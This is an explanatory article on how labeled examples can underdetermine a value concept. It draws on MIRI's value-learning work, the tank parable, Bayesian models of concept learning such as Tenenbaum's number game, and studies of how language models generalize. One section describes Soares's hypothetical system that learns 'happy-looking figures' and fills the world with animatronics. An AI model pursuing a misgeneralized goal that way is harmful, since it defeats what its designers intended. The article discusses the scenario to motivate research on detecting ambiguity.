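# Detecting when labeled examples underdetermine the value concept a system is meant to learn

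## What does it mean for labeled examples to underdetermine a value concept?

Machine learning systems often learn a category from examples. People judge a set of cases, and a training procedure looks for a rule that reproduces their verdicts. This method works well for categories such as "cat". AI safety researchers have long considered it for *value concepts*, which are categories such as "good outcome" or "harm" that designers want a system to learn and then act on. A *labeled example* of a value concept is a description of a case plus a person's verdict on whether the concept applies.

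Labeled examples *underdetermine* a value concept when several incompatible concepts agree with every label, so a system can fit its training data perfectly and still learn the wrong concept. Developers train on examples because nobody knows how to write value concepts down. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compares this to recognizing cats in videos, where a programmer can hardly state a formal criterion for a cat but can train a recognizer. However, any set of examples is small compared with the range of cases the system will meet. People care about much more than they can demonstrate through their actions, so the system has to predict the rest from a limited sample. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem.

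### Four scenes and 4,096 concepts

Suppose a system has to learn the concept "good scene". Each scene contains one figure, and the system describes the scene by four *features*, or properties that vary between scenes: the figure looks happy, the figure has a mind, the scene lies in a valley, and it is windy. Each feature is either present or absent, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible scenes. A *hypothesis* is one candidate for the concept, treated here as the set of scenes it classifies as good. Each of the 16 scenes can be in or out of that set, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 hypotheses, which together make up the *hypothesis space*.

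A person now labels four scenes, calling a scene good exactly when the figure looks happy. The scenes cover every combination of looking happy or not and being in a valley or not, but the figure always has a mind and the air is always still. The table lists these four scenes, then three unlabeled ones, with the label each would get under three hypotheses.

| Looks happy | Has a mind | In a valley | Windy | Person's label | "Looks happy" | "Looks happy and has a mind" | "Looks happy and no wind" |
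|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no | good | good | good | good |
| yes | yes | no | no | good | good | good | good |
| no | yes | yes | no | not good | not good | not good | not good |
| no | yes | no | no | not good | not good | not good | not good |
| yes | no | yes | no | none | good | not good | good |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | none | good | good | not good |
| yes | no | yes | yes | none | good | not good | not good |

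The four labels fix the verdict on four scenes but not on the other twelve, so 2^12 = 4,096 hypotheses agree with every label. These are the *consistent hypotheses*, which machine learning also calls the version space. They include the three in the table, which disagree on every unseen scene in which the figure looks happy. A smiling puppet in still air is good according to "looks happy" and "looks happy and no wind", but not according to the hypothesis that requires a mind.

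For each of the twelve unseen scenes, 2,048 of the 4,096 consistent hypotheses include it and 2,048 leave it out. A learner with no preference among hypotheses therefore gives every unseen scene a probability of one half, whether it shows a weeping person on a windy hill or a smiling puppet. Labeling another scene halves the number of consistent hypotheses, but the remaining ones still split evenly on every other unseen scene. Such a learner could classify all 16 scenes only by memorizing a label for each.

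The same argument applies to numbers other than four. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's artificial intelligence textbook gives the general count in the section *7.6 Limitations*: *m* yes/no features allow 2^(2^*m*) possible concepts, and *n* distinct examples fix the labels of only those *n* cases. The section also states the no-free-lunch theorem: for any two predictors A and B, there are as many concepts consistent with the evidence on which A does better on unseen cases as there are on which B does. Learning beyond the examples thus requires some prior preference among hypotheses, usually called a "bias", as in the title of Mitchell's *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980).

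The most common bias favors the simplest hypothesis that fits the examples. Here that is "looks happy", which is probably not what the person had in mind. Simplicity also depends on the features used to describe the cases. Poole and Mackworth show that a concept that needs a large decision tree with one set of features can be a single feature in another set that describes exactly the same cases. If the designers had given the system a feature "is happy", true of figures that look happy and have a mind, the second hypothesis in the table would be as short as the first.

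Disagreement among consistent hypotheses can't tell a system when its examples are a problem, because with an unrestricted hypothesis space such disagreement exists for every case outside the training set. Most of the 4,096 hypotheses are concepts that no person would propose, such as "looks happy, or else has no mind and stands weeping on a windy hill". The condition worth detecting is *inductive ambiguity*, in which several *plausible* consistent hypotheses disagree about cases that *matter*. The labels don't define "plausible" or "matter".

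Minds and wind are both *underspecified features*, meaning that the data do not settle how they affect the verdict, because neither ever varied. Having a mind and having no wind could be swapped in the table without changing the training data for the four labels. Yet most people would immediately say that the lack of a puppet example matters and the lack of a windy one does not. Whatever leads a learner to ask about minds and ignore wind has to come from somewhere other than these labels.

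Robotics researchers now use similar terms. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) distinguishes the features that a person's teaching covered well from those it left underspecified. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives the example of teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The teacher gives demonstrations instead of labels, which makes the problem harder because a feature that varies between demonstrations may be one the teacher does not care about or one the teacher was not attending to. In the four scenes, by contrast, the person judged both valleys and hills, but even those labels show only that the valley is irrelevant when there is a mind and no wind.

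### Where the problem comes from

The examples of the puppets, the hills and the wind all originated with Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on AI alignment. MIRI's announcement, *New report*, appeared on January 29, 2015. In a section on "unforeseen inductions", Soares imagined a training set in which real cases of happy people have high ratings and real cases of pointless suffering have low ones. The simplest generalization may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and a system that acts on it may build animatronics. The designers could easily fail to prevent this because they would not think to include a smiling machine with a low rating.

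Underdetermination is a worse problem when a system acts on its concept than when it only sorts pictures. Soares pictured outcomes along three axes: how many happy-looking figures there are, how large they are, and how much they matter morally. Nearly all human experience lies in one small region, where happy-looking figures are about two meters tall and matter a good deal. A system that maximizes the number of figures has a strong incentive to leave that region, because smaller figures require fewer resources and so it can make more of them. This pushes it toward cases that the examples don't cover and on which the hypotheses consistent with the examples disagree.

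Soares concluded that a safe learner must be able to find plausibly relevant dimensions on which it has no training data, and ask its operators about them. How to find them was left as an open problem, along with a worry that the system might spend weeks on wind and elevation before it got to brains. (Soares treated separately the case of a system whose model of the world changes, so that its old labels no longer refer to anything in it.)

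The following year, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed the problem first among eight research topics for MIRI. They called it *inductive ambiguity identification*, a name they credit to a 2014 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. They asked how to train a system to detect cases whose classification the training data leave highly underdetermined, and to report those cases to people. They added that the system should query the user only when necessary, which rules out asking about everything. They had in mind guarantees that after some period the system makes no significant mistakes, a stricter standard than the low average error that ordinary machine learning aims for.

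Kaj Sotala, who had just written a paper on concept learning, responded to Soares's report by saying that this problem was one of the classic questions in the study of human concepts. A child who hears the word "horse" applied to three horses could take it to mean all horses, all horses except Clydesdales, or all animals. The cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues had explained in 2011 why the child settles on the first, partly by a *size principle* that favors smaller concepts. Soares accepted the point and added references to both. As *My new paper* summarizes, Sotala proposed that the human brain seems to form concepts by a fairly limited set of mechanisms, so an AI system built on similar mechanisms might arrive at similar versions of fuzzy concepts such as well-being or rights. If so, psychology could help choose among hypotheses that the labels leave open.

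### The tank parable

Soares and the MIRI agenda both introduced the problem with an old story. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1992, the US Army trained a neural network to recognize tanks partly hidden among trees. The network did very well, even on photographs held out of training, but failed completely on new pictures the researchers took in the same woods. Someone eventually noticed that the training pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognize shadows.

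This example has the same structure as the four scenes. Both "contains a tank" and "was taken in sunshine" fit every label. The withheld photographs came from the same two days as the training photographs, so testing on them could not show which concept the system had learned. A person looking through the pictures might have asked which one was meant.

The story varies between tellings. Soares and Taylor and colleagues both cite the Dreyfus article, but in Soares's version the tanks were photographed under cloud and the empty woods in sunshine, while in Taylor and colleagues' version a network tells Soviet tanks from American ones. Gwern Branwen collected dozens of variants in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. In some, the network relies on the time of day, in others on how a laboratory developed the film, and the tanks are sometimes plywood. None of the variants leads back to a report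 of the experiment. Jeff Kaufman, who also searched for the source, noted in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that the Dreyfus article calls the story a "legend", while a book Hubert Dreyfus published the same year repeats it almost word for word without that qualification.

Two real events may lie behind the story. In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall built a system for the Army that recognized tanks in aerial photographs. By Kanal's account, it worked well enough that the Army classified the final reports. An earlier study by the same group describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, so the system was unlikely to have relied on overall brightness. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled the other event in 2013. About half a century earlier, at a talk in Los Angeles, he had suggested that the speaker's network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from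 dim ones. Branwen guesses that the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work and that people retelling the story turned Fredkin's objection into a finding. The link between the two events is conjecture, but the verdict that the story probably never happened looks sound.

Similar failures do happen. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, had students photograph 54 classes of insects preserved in alcohol. They worked through one box at a time, each holding a single class, and the bubbles that formed in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier was surprisingly accurate, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that drive a classification, showed that it relied on the bubbles and ignored the insects. Dietterich called it "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". Branwen thinks such failures are less common than the parable suggests, since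 modern image networks train on large and varied collections, often with the brightness deliberately altered. This is a reason to expect fewer accidents with brightness, but it is much less reassuring about features that nobody thought to vary.

### Noise, vagueness, shift and disagreement

Several other defects of training data look like underdetermination and call for different remedies.

**Label noise** is error in the labels, as when someone means to mark a smiling person as good but clicks the wrong button. Asking again, or asking several people, usually fixes this, though *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) warns that real annotation errors are structured, unlike the random flips that many correction methods assume. In the four-scene example, every label is already correct, so a thousand more labels on the same four scenes would not rule out any of the 4,096 hypotheses.

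**Vague boundaries** are part of the concept itself. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) contrasts "tall", which has one meaning but no exact height at which it begins to apply, with "harmful", which can mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. A figure with half a smile is a vague case of looking happy, so the person who supplies the labels may have no firm answer to give. With the smiling puppet, the person may have a firm answer that nobody has asked for. The same word can be both vague and underdetermined by its examples. If the examples are all burns and broken bones, they do not show whether "harmful" includes humiliation, and once a person has said that it does, there will still be borderline cases of humiliation.

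**Distribution shift** is a change in the cases that reach a system after training. Taylor and colleagues regard it as very close to their own problem, and a shift often exposes an ambiguity in the training data. But a shift can also cause failures when the training data was not ambiguous. One image network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. Because the ink carried real information about the doctors' judgment, the training data favored the wrong rule, which failed on lesions that no doctor had yet marked. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) separates this kind of structural mismatch from *underspecification*, in which a training procedure can return many predictors that do equally well on withheld data. Under a structural mismatch, two identically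 trained networks should show the same defect. D'Amour and colleagues retrained networks, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random seed. In applications from medical imaging to language processing, the networks did equally well on withheld data but performed differently on tests built to probe particular weaknesses, which shows that the training data had not determined their behavior on those tests.

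**Disagreement among labelers** means that people give different verdicts on the same case. One rater may prefer a long chatbot answer and another a short one, without either being mistaken. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traced such disagreements to differences over length, format and when a model should refuse, to ambiguous prompts, and to errors. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites its finding that, in two public collections of human judgments on model answers, raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Such disagreement is visible in the data if someone keeps the individual labels, but examples can underdetermine a concept even when all labelers agree. A labeler who cares only that figures look happy and one who also requires them to have minds would give the same verdicts on all four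 training scenes and first disagree over the puppet.

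## How do people generalize from a few examples?

A learner can't work out from labels alone that it should ask about minds and ignore wind, yet people make choices of this kind all the time. A child learning the word "horse" has to choose what the word covers, because the first few horses also fit narrower and broader meanings. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, point out that children of two or three work out roughly what such words cover from a handful of examples, often without anyone telling them what a word does *not* cover.

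One influential explanation is that people weigh candidate concepts by probability. Tenenbaum tested this idea in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, using an artificial task called the *number game*.

### The number game

In one game, a computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the others. The player sees a few numbers picked at random from those the program accepts, and has to judge which others it would accept. When the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, people say that the program would accept 32 and reject 10, even though "even numbers" and "all numbers under 80" fit the examples as well as "powers of two" does.

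Tenenbaum's model starts from a hypothesis space of 5,083 candidate concepts, a tiny fraction of the 2^100 possible sets of numbers from 1 to 100. The 33 mathematical hypotheses include the odd numbers, squares, primes, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers that end in the same digit. The other 5,050 are all the intervals, such as 16 to 23. Each hypothesis *h* has a *prior* probability *p*(*h*), its probability before the learner sees any examples. Half of the total prior probability is divided equally among the mathematical hypotheses, and the rest is divided among the intervals, with the largest portions going to those about ten numbers long.

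The next ingredient is the *likelihood*, the probability of seeing these particular examples if *h* were the true concept. Write |*h*| for the number of cases in *h*. If the program picks each example at random from the concept, any given member has a 1/|*h*| chance of coming up, so for a set *X* of *n* examples:

*p*(*X* | *h*) = 1/|*h*|^*n* if *h* contains every example, and 0 otherwise.

Under the size principle, examples that fit two concepts favor the smaller one. There are 50 even numbers from 1 to 100 but only 6 powers of two from 2 to 64, so each example that is a power of two favors "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of 50/6. Four such examples favor it by (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1. (Counting 1 as a power of two would lower the odds to about 2,600 to 1.) All four examples are consistent with "even numbers", but four even numbers drawn at random would be unlikely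 to all be powers of two. The formula assumes that the examples are drawn from the concept itself, which is often false for labeled data.

Bayes' rule combines the two quantities into a *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis after the examples:

*p*(*h* | *X*) = *p*(*X* | *h*) *p*(*h*) / Σ *p*(*X* | *h*′) *p*(*h*′),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses *h*′. To predict whether a new number belongs to the concept, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it. This last step, *hypothesis averaging*, lets every surviving hypothesis affect the prediction in proportion to its probability.

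The table shows the calculation for the single example 16 and then for all four examples. To keep the arithmetic short, it omits the intervals and gives the mathematical hypotheses equal priors.

| Hypothesis | Size | Posterior after 16 | Posterior after 16, 8, 2, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of four | 3 | 40% | 0 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 20% | 99.98% |
| Squares | 10 | 12% | 0 |
| Numbers ending in 6 | 10 | 12% | 0 |
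| Multiples of eight | 12 | 10% | 0 |
| Multiples of four | 25 | 5% | 0 |
| Even numbers | 50 | 2% | 0.02% |

After one example, every hypothesis has a probability below one half. Adding up the relevant rows gives the number 8 a 37% chance of belonging to the concept, 6 a 14% chance and 9 a 12% chance. After four examples, 32 almost certainly belongs and 10 almost certainly does not.

Four examples can also leave more doubt. For 60, 80, 10 and 30, "multiples of ten" beats "multiples of five" by only (20/10)^4, or 16 to 1, so 35 still has about a 6% chance of fitting the concept. The examples 16, 23, 19 and 20 follow no simple rule, and the leading candidates are intervals of similar size. The interval from 16 to 23 beats the one from 15 to 24 by only (10/8)^4, or about 2.4 to 1, and many other intervals are almost as likely.

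Tenenbaum showed such examples to eight people and asked them to rate the probability that each of 30 test numbers belonged to the same concept. Given only 16, they rated most numbers about equally, but rated 8 slightly higher than 6 or 9, and 17 slightly higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, or after 60, 80, 10 and 30, their ratings were all close to 0 or 1. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, their ratings declined with distance from the examples and fell below one half about two or three numbers beyond them, roughly the usual gap between neighboring examples.

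The model's predictions fitted these ratings with an R² of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Tenenbaum compared it with two simpler models. SIM drops the size principle and weights consistent hypotheses only by their priors. It reproduced people's hesitation after one example, but its predictions did not become more definite after four (R² = 0.74). MIN keeps the size principle but uses only the smallest consistent hypothesis. It did well on the powers of two. When 16 is the only example, however, the smallest consistent hypothesis is the interval containing only 16, so MIN does not generalize at all (R² = 0.47 overall).

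### Confidence and hesitation from one calculation

Psychologists had often attributed rule-like and similarity-like judgments to separate mental systems. In Tenenbaum's model, both come from the same posterior. Predictions are close to yes or no when one hypothesis has nearly all the probability, and graded when the probability is spread over many hypotheses. The psychologist Roger Shepard had derived a law by which generalization from one case to another decays exponentially with the distance between them. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (2001), by Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths, extended Shepard's theory to several examples at once and to hypotheses of any structure, including ones that do not correspond to regions in a space.

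The spread of the posterior could therefore signal inductive ambiguity. The learner in the four scenes of the previous section gave every unseen scene a probability of one half, so its uncertainty could not help it choose which scene to ask about. A learner with a good prior is uncertain about some cases and confident about others, and it can measure that uncertainty with the same calculation that produces its predictions.

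The spread over hypotheses can still mislead, because different hypotheses may classify most cases the same way. After the examples 16, 23, 19 and 20, the posterior covers many intervals, but all of them include 18, almost none include 70, and they differ mainly on a few numbers near the edges. After 16 alone, the remaining hypotheses differ on numbers all over the range. A useful signal would therefore have to track how much the hypotheses differ on individual cases, which entropy and related measures can quantify. The posterior also contains no information about which of those cases matter.

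### Learning words

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the same model on a more natural task. They told 22 students that a puppet spoke a different language and needed help picking out objects. The students saw one or three photographs with a made-up name, such as "fep", and then chose the other feps from 24 photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles. A set of three examples could be three Dalmatians, three different dogs or three different animals, with matching sets for vegetables and vehicles.

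The researchers then ran two experiments with three- and four-year-olds, using toys. The table shows the students' results and those of the 36 children in the second experiment, averaged over the three domains. For the children, the narrow examples were terriers instead of Dalmatians.

| Examples of a "fep" | Students choosing other dogs | Students choosing other animals | Children choosing other dogs | Children choosing other animals |
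|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three dogs of one breed | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The first two rows are the most informative. Three Dalmatians are consistent with the same kinds as one Dalmatian (Dalmatians, dogs and animals), so a learner that only crosses out contradicted hypotheses would give the same answers in both cases. Yet the students' choice of other dogs fell from 76% to 16%. The size principle predicts this drop, because three Dalmatians in a row would be a strange coincidence if "fep" meant any dog.

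Three different dogs had the opposite effect, raising the figure from 76% to 91%. The best guess was "dogs" before and after, so a learner that remembered only its best guess would have answered the same way both times. People evidently kept some record of how sure they were.

The experimenter named the single toy three times and each of the three toys once, so that the children heard the word equally often in both cases. Choices of other dogs still fell from 40% with one toy to 6% with three, which suggests that the children were responding to the number of separate examples and not just to how often the word was paired with a kind of object.

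These results also depend on the prior. Xu and Tenenbaum note that if every possible set of objects had the same prior, the size principle would always favor the set containing only the examples, and the learner would never generalize. They built their hypothesis space from students' ratings of how similar the objects were, which a clustering program arranged into a tree of nested groups. Groups that stood out clearly from their neighbors received higher priors. One group consisted of dogs with a lot of white on them. It was slightly smaller than the group of all dogs, so the size principle favored it whenever the examples all happened to be white. But the prior for all dogs was almost six times as high, which outweighed that advantage.

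### Learning which features tend to matter

In the case of the puppet and the wind, the learner therefore needs its prior to choose between concepts that fit the labels equally well. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) explains how a learner could acquire part of this prior from concepts it has already learned.

In an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that each holds either all black or all white marbles. They then draw one black marble from a new bag and conclude that the whole bag is black. One marble alone is weak evidence about a bag, but the earlier bags support the *overhypothesis* that every bag in the stack has marbles of a single color. An overhypothesis is an abstract belief that shapes more specific hypotheses.

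The model of Kemp and colleagues uses Bayes' rule to learn on two levels at once from the same marbles. On the lower level, it estimates the mix of colors in each bag. On the upper level, it estimates the average mix across the whole stack and a number α that describes how much the marbles within a bag vary. If α is small, each bag is nearly uniform, and if it is large, each bag resembles the whole stack. After ten all-white bags and ten all-black ones, the model infers a small α, so one black marble from a new bag is almost as informative as twenty would be. After twenty mixed bags, it infers a large α and learns little from one marble. If α were fixed in advance, the model would draw the same conclusion about the new bag in both cases.

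When cases have several features, each feature gets its own α. In a 1983 experiment by Richard Nisbett and colleagues, people imagined visiting a Pacific island and meeting one member of the Barratos tribe, who was brown and obese. They concluded that most Barratos were brown but estimated that a much smaller proportion were obese. The model generalizes in the same way after being given data on twenty tribes, each with members who share a skin color but differ in weight. Children similarly come to expect objects with the same name to have the same shape, whatever their color or texture. Laboratory training can produce this "shape bias" earlier than it normally appears.

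By the same reasoning, a system that had already learned many value concepts might find that having a mind usually affects the verdict and that wind rarely does. It could then treat the missing puppet as a gap and the missing wind as unimportant. However, Kemp and colleagues did not test value concepts, and their model learns the importance only of features they have already listed. They also fix the expectations at the top level. They suggest adding levels until the top one is simple enough to be innate, so the prior is never learned entirely from experience.

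### Did the modelers choose the priors to fit?

The main criticism of Bayesian models of the mind concerns this freedom. Marcus and Davis (2013) argue in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* that researchers tend to report the tasks on which people look rational, and that they choose priors and other assumptions after seeing the data. To support the first point, they list Xu and Tenenbaum's result alongside studies in which people's use of varied examples looked less than optimal.

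Marcus and Davis's best example of the second point involves the size principle. In 2006, Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to guess the length of a poem after hearing that a friend's favorite line was, say, line 5. Their model assumed that every line of a poem is equally likely to be someone's favorite. Marcus and Davis checked an online collection of favorite passages and found that they were mostly first or last lines, with last lines about twice as common. A model that includes this fact makes very different predictions. They conclude that nobody can judge such a model without independent data on people's priors, because its fit depends on which priors people really have.

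The criticism applies in part to the word-learning study. The model's correlation with the students' average choices rose from 0.89 to 0.99 when Xu and Tenenbaum made everyday categories such as "dog" ten times as probable in the prior, a figure they tuned to the same data. The same students also provided the similarity ratings used to build the hypothesis space, and were told to base them on whatever had mattered to them in the word task. But the tuned number does not explain the main result. With the same prior, a version without the size principle did not narrow its generalizations after three examples, and a version without hypothesis averaging did not show uncertainty after one.

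*Relevant and Robust* (Goodman, Frank and colleagues, 2015) replied to Marcus and Davis, who said the reply did not ease their concerns. The usual defense of these models is that they do not assume people are optimal. A model computes what someone with a certain prior should conclude, and the prior is a hypothesis about people that new experiments can test.

In 2016, Eric Bigelow and Steven Piantadosi published number game judgments from 606 people on 255 sets of examples. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared these judgments with several versions of Tenenbaum's model, using a measure of divergence that runs from 0 (identical answers) to 1. The divergence was 0.36 for the version that splits the prior equally between mathematical rules and intervals, and 0.30 for the best-fitting version, which gives rules 90% of the prior. Using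 only the most probable hypothesis, instead of averaging over hypotheses, increased the divergence to 0.60.

Removing the size principle, by contrast, gave 0.33, slightly better than the equal-split version that included it. The larger data set therefore strongly supports averaging, but it supports the size principle less clearly than the data from Tenenbaum's eight participants did. People in the larger data set still show some preference for smaller concepts. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, found that people's majority answers matched the smallest consistent rule more often as the number of examples grew, though less reliably than the Bayesian model's answers did.

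For a designer, averaging over hypotheses is the more important part because it carries uncertainty about the concept into each prediction. But a machine that copies the method also needs a prior. If its designers give too little probability to hypotheses that involve minds, its posterior can look sharp in cases where a person would hesitate.

### Do language models generalize in the same way?

Language models have no explicit list of hypotheses, so researchers have to infer how the models generalize by looking at their answers. Padmanabhan and colleagues gave number-game questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B. They also made a version with cities, where Frankfurt and Marseille could be examples of European cities or of cities in the northern hemisphere. When asked directly whether the program that produced the examples would also produce a given number or city, the models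 showed no clear preference for smaller concepts as examples accumulated. Llama-3-8B answered "yes" for 85% of the numbers, while people did so for 24%. After seeing 93, 43, 83 and 53, people strongly favored "ends in 3" over "odd", but GPT-4o did not.

The researchers then listed the properties of each number in the prompt, for instance that 64 is even, a square and a power of two. With these properties listed, GPT-4o's answers closely followed the human pattern. GPT-4o had identified such properties almost perfectly when asked directly, but it did not use them to compare hypotheses until the prompt included them. Showing it two worked examples of reasoning from a property to an answer had a similar effect.

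Bazigaran and Sohn found the opposite error in OpenAI's o1-mini. Given a single number, it rarely accepted any other, while people accepted both nearby numbers and numbers that shared a property with the example. The difference shrank with more examples and was small with four. The version of the Bayesian model that matched o1-mini best and people worst ignores the prior and picks the hypothesis with the highest likelihood, much like Tenenbaum's MIN. DeepSeek-V3 also largely failed to generalize beyond the examples. The prompt encouraged direct yes-or-no answers, which may have contributed. The result is still a concern for anyone hoping to detect ambiguity from such answers, because o1-mini answered "no" to almost every other number after a single example, when the concept is most ambiguous.

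These models are now old. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 psychology experiments covering concept learning, moral judgment and many other kinds of everyday reasoning. On text-only experiments, the best model's average answers matched people's with an R² of 0.59, while the reliability of the human answers, estimated by comparing random halves of the participants, was 0.93. Larger models were more humanlike, but improvement over these two years was much slower than in mathematics or coding. A difference in reasoning ability does not seem to explain the gap. On the eleven experiments with reported accuracy scores, people averaged 79% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

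Wu and colleagues also noticed that a model asked the same question repeatedly gave nearly the same answer each time, even where people's answers varied, so they asked the models to state a probability for each possible answer. On text, the best stated distribution diverged from the human one by 0.10, while the distributions from two halves of the human participants diverged by 0.05. A model may therefore be able to describe a range of answers that repeated sampling would not reveal.

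## How does the way examples were chosen change what they show?

In Tenenbaum's number game, the program draws its examples from the concept itself, and the players know that it does. The size principle depends on this. Data on value concepts are rarely collected this way. More often, someone gathers cases and then asks people to judge them. If all the good cases look alike, that may only reflect which cases the collector chose to gather.

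### Three ways to choose an example

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, imagine a speaker who wants to convey the concept "cat" in a room that holds *n* objects. Under *weak sampling*, the speaker picks any object at random, perhaps a desk, and says whether it is a cat. The pick does not depend on the concept, so every hypothesis that agrees with the label gives the example the same probability:

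*p*(*x* | *h*) = 1/*n* if *h* agrees with the label, and 0 otherwise.

Under *strong sampling*, the speaker picks at random from the cats alone, as the program does in the number game. Each member of the concept therefore has probability 1/|*h*|, where |*h*| is again the number of members.

A helpful teacher does neither of these. Under *pedagogical sampling*, the teacher favors examples *d* that will lead the learner to the right hypothesis:

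*p*_teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ *p*_learner(*h* | *d*)^α.

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the most useful examples. When α is 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the concept.

### The four scenes again

In the four-scene example, a person called a scene good exactly when the figure looked happy, but every figure had a mind and the air was always still. Suppose a learner has narrowed the candidates to three, with priors of 0.45 for "looks happy", 0.45 for "looks happy and has a mind" and 0.10 for "looks happy and no wind". It then sees the two scenes the person labeled good.

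Under weak sampling, all three hypotheses give these labels the same probability, so the posterior equals the prior. Under strong sampling, the learner multiplies each prior by 1/|*h*|², which gives 0.45/64 = 0.0070, 0.45/16 = 0.0281 and 0.10/16 = 0.0063. Dividing each product by the sum of all three gives the posterior. The last column of the table shows the result if the person had labeled ten good scenes, all again with minds and in still air.

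| Hypothesis | Scenes it includes | Prior, and posterior under weak sampling | Strong sampling, two good scenes | Strong sampling, ten good scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Looks happy" | 8 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.001 |
| "Looks happy and has a mind" | 4 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| "Looks happy and no wind" | 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The weak-sampling learner estimates a 55% chance that a smiling puppet in still air is good, which is a clear reason to ask. The strong-sampling learner estimates 32% after two examples and 18% after ten. For a smiling puppet on a windy hill, its estimate after ten examples is below 0.1%.

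The weak-sampling learner is right in this case, because the person chose scenes by going through the combinations of looking happy and being in a valley, not by drawing from the good scenes, and never thought of puppets. The strong-sampling learner treats the absence of puppets as evidence against them and grows more confident with each further example that lacks them. Its conclusion about minds may happen to be correct, but the same calculation also raises the probability of the wind hypothesis, for which the data are equally poor evidence. A system that asks only when its posterior is spread out would therefore stop asking about puppets as its designers supplied more of the same data.

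The two scenes labeled "not good" complicate this. Shafto and colleagues mention a version of strong sampling in which someone chooses the labels first and then draws a random case to fit each one. If a mind were required, smiling puppets would be labeled "not good", but neither of those two scenes has a puppet either. A learner that treats all four scenes as sampled this way ends up with probabilities of 0.32, 0.56 and 0.12. It now takes the absence of puppets partly as evidence that a mind is required and partly as evidence that it isn't, although no labeled scene shows how a puppet should be judged.

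A learner can also make the opposite mistake and assume weak sampling when the examples do come from the concept. It then ignores good evidence. Shown a hundred Dalmatians and no other dog, it would still think the word might well mean "dog". It would have to ask questions whose answers it could have inferred, but the ambiguity would stay visible.

### What people assume about their examples

People often have to guess how their examples came about. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling assumptions in inductive generalization*, suspected that many settle on something between the two extremes. They give the case of a drinker whose first four beers are all Australian and contain about 4.6% alcohol. The drinker should not conclude that every beer is like this, because bars that serve one of these brands tend to serve the others. (Duvel, from Belgium, has 8.5%.) Their model therefore treats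 each example as strongly sampled with probability θ and weakly sampled otherwise:

*p*(*x* | *h*) = (1 − θ)/|*X*| + θ/|*h*| if *h* contains *x*, and 0 otherwise,

where |*X*| is the number of all possible cases.

To estimate θ, Navarro and colleagues gave 22 students three problems, such as judging which temperatures a bacterium can survive. The students saw a few temperatures at which it survives, then more, and rated 24 others after each set. Nobody told them how the examples were chosen. When the new examples fell within the old range, ratings for temperatures outside it dropped by only 2.3 percentage points on average. The best-fitting θ was mostly low in two problems and higher in the third, and it varied widely between students.

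In a second experiment with 20 people, the story hinted at how the fruit had been chosen. Either a local guide had offered the explorer delicious fruit, or the explorer had gathered fruit more or less at random. The hint made no difference to θ.

Giving a machine a low θ as a hedge only delays the false confidence. With θ = 0.2, each good scene in the example favors "looks happy and has a mind" over "looks happy" by 4 to 3, so ten such scenes favor it by about 18 to 1. Navarro and colleagues point out that for any θ above zero, the model reaches the same conclusion as strong sampling once there are enough examples. A large data set with a systematic gap would therefore produce false confidence even with a low θ.

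People also respond to whether they see one category or two. In *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019) used rectangles with a line inside that varied in position or height. In one experiment, 300 people saw either four or twelve examples of a single category, spread over the same range. Those who saw twelve were about 13 percentage points less likely to include new items beyond that range, as the size principle predicts.

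In another experiment, 382 people also saw four examples of a second category. This time, people who saw twelve examples of the first category were 7 points more likely to assign it the items that lay between the two. The effect appeared when people chose between the categories, but was not clear when they rated probabilities. People showed no sign of following the size principle in this task, which resembles learning a value concept from labels, since those labels usually cover both good and bad cases.

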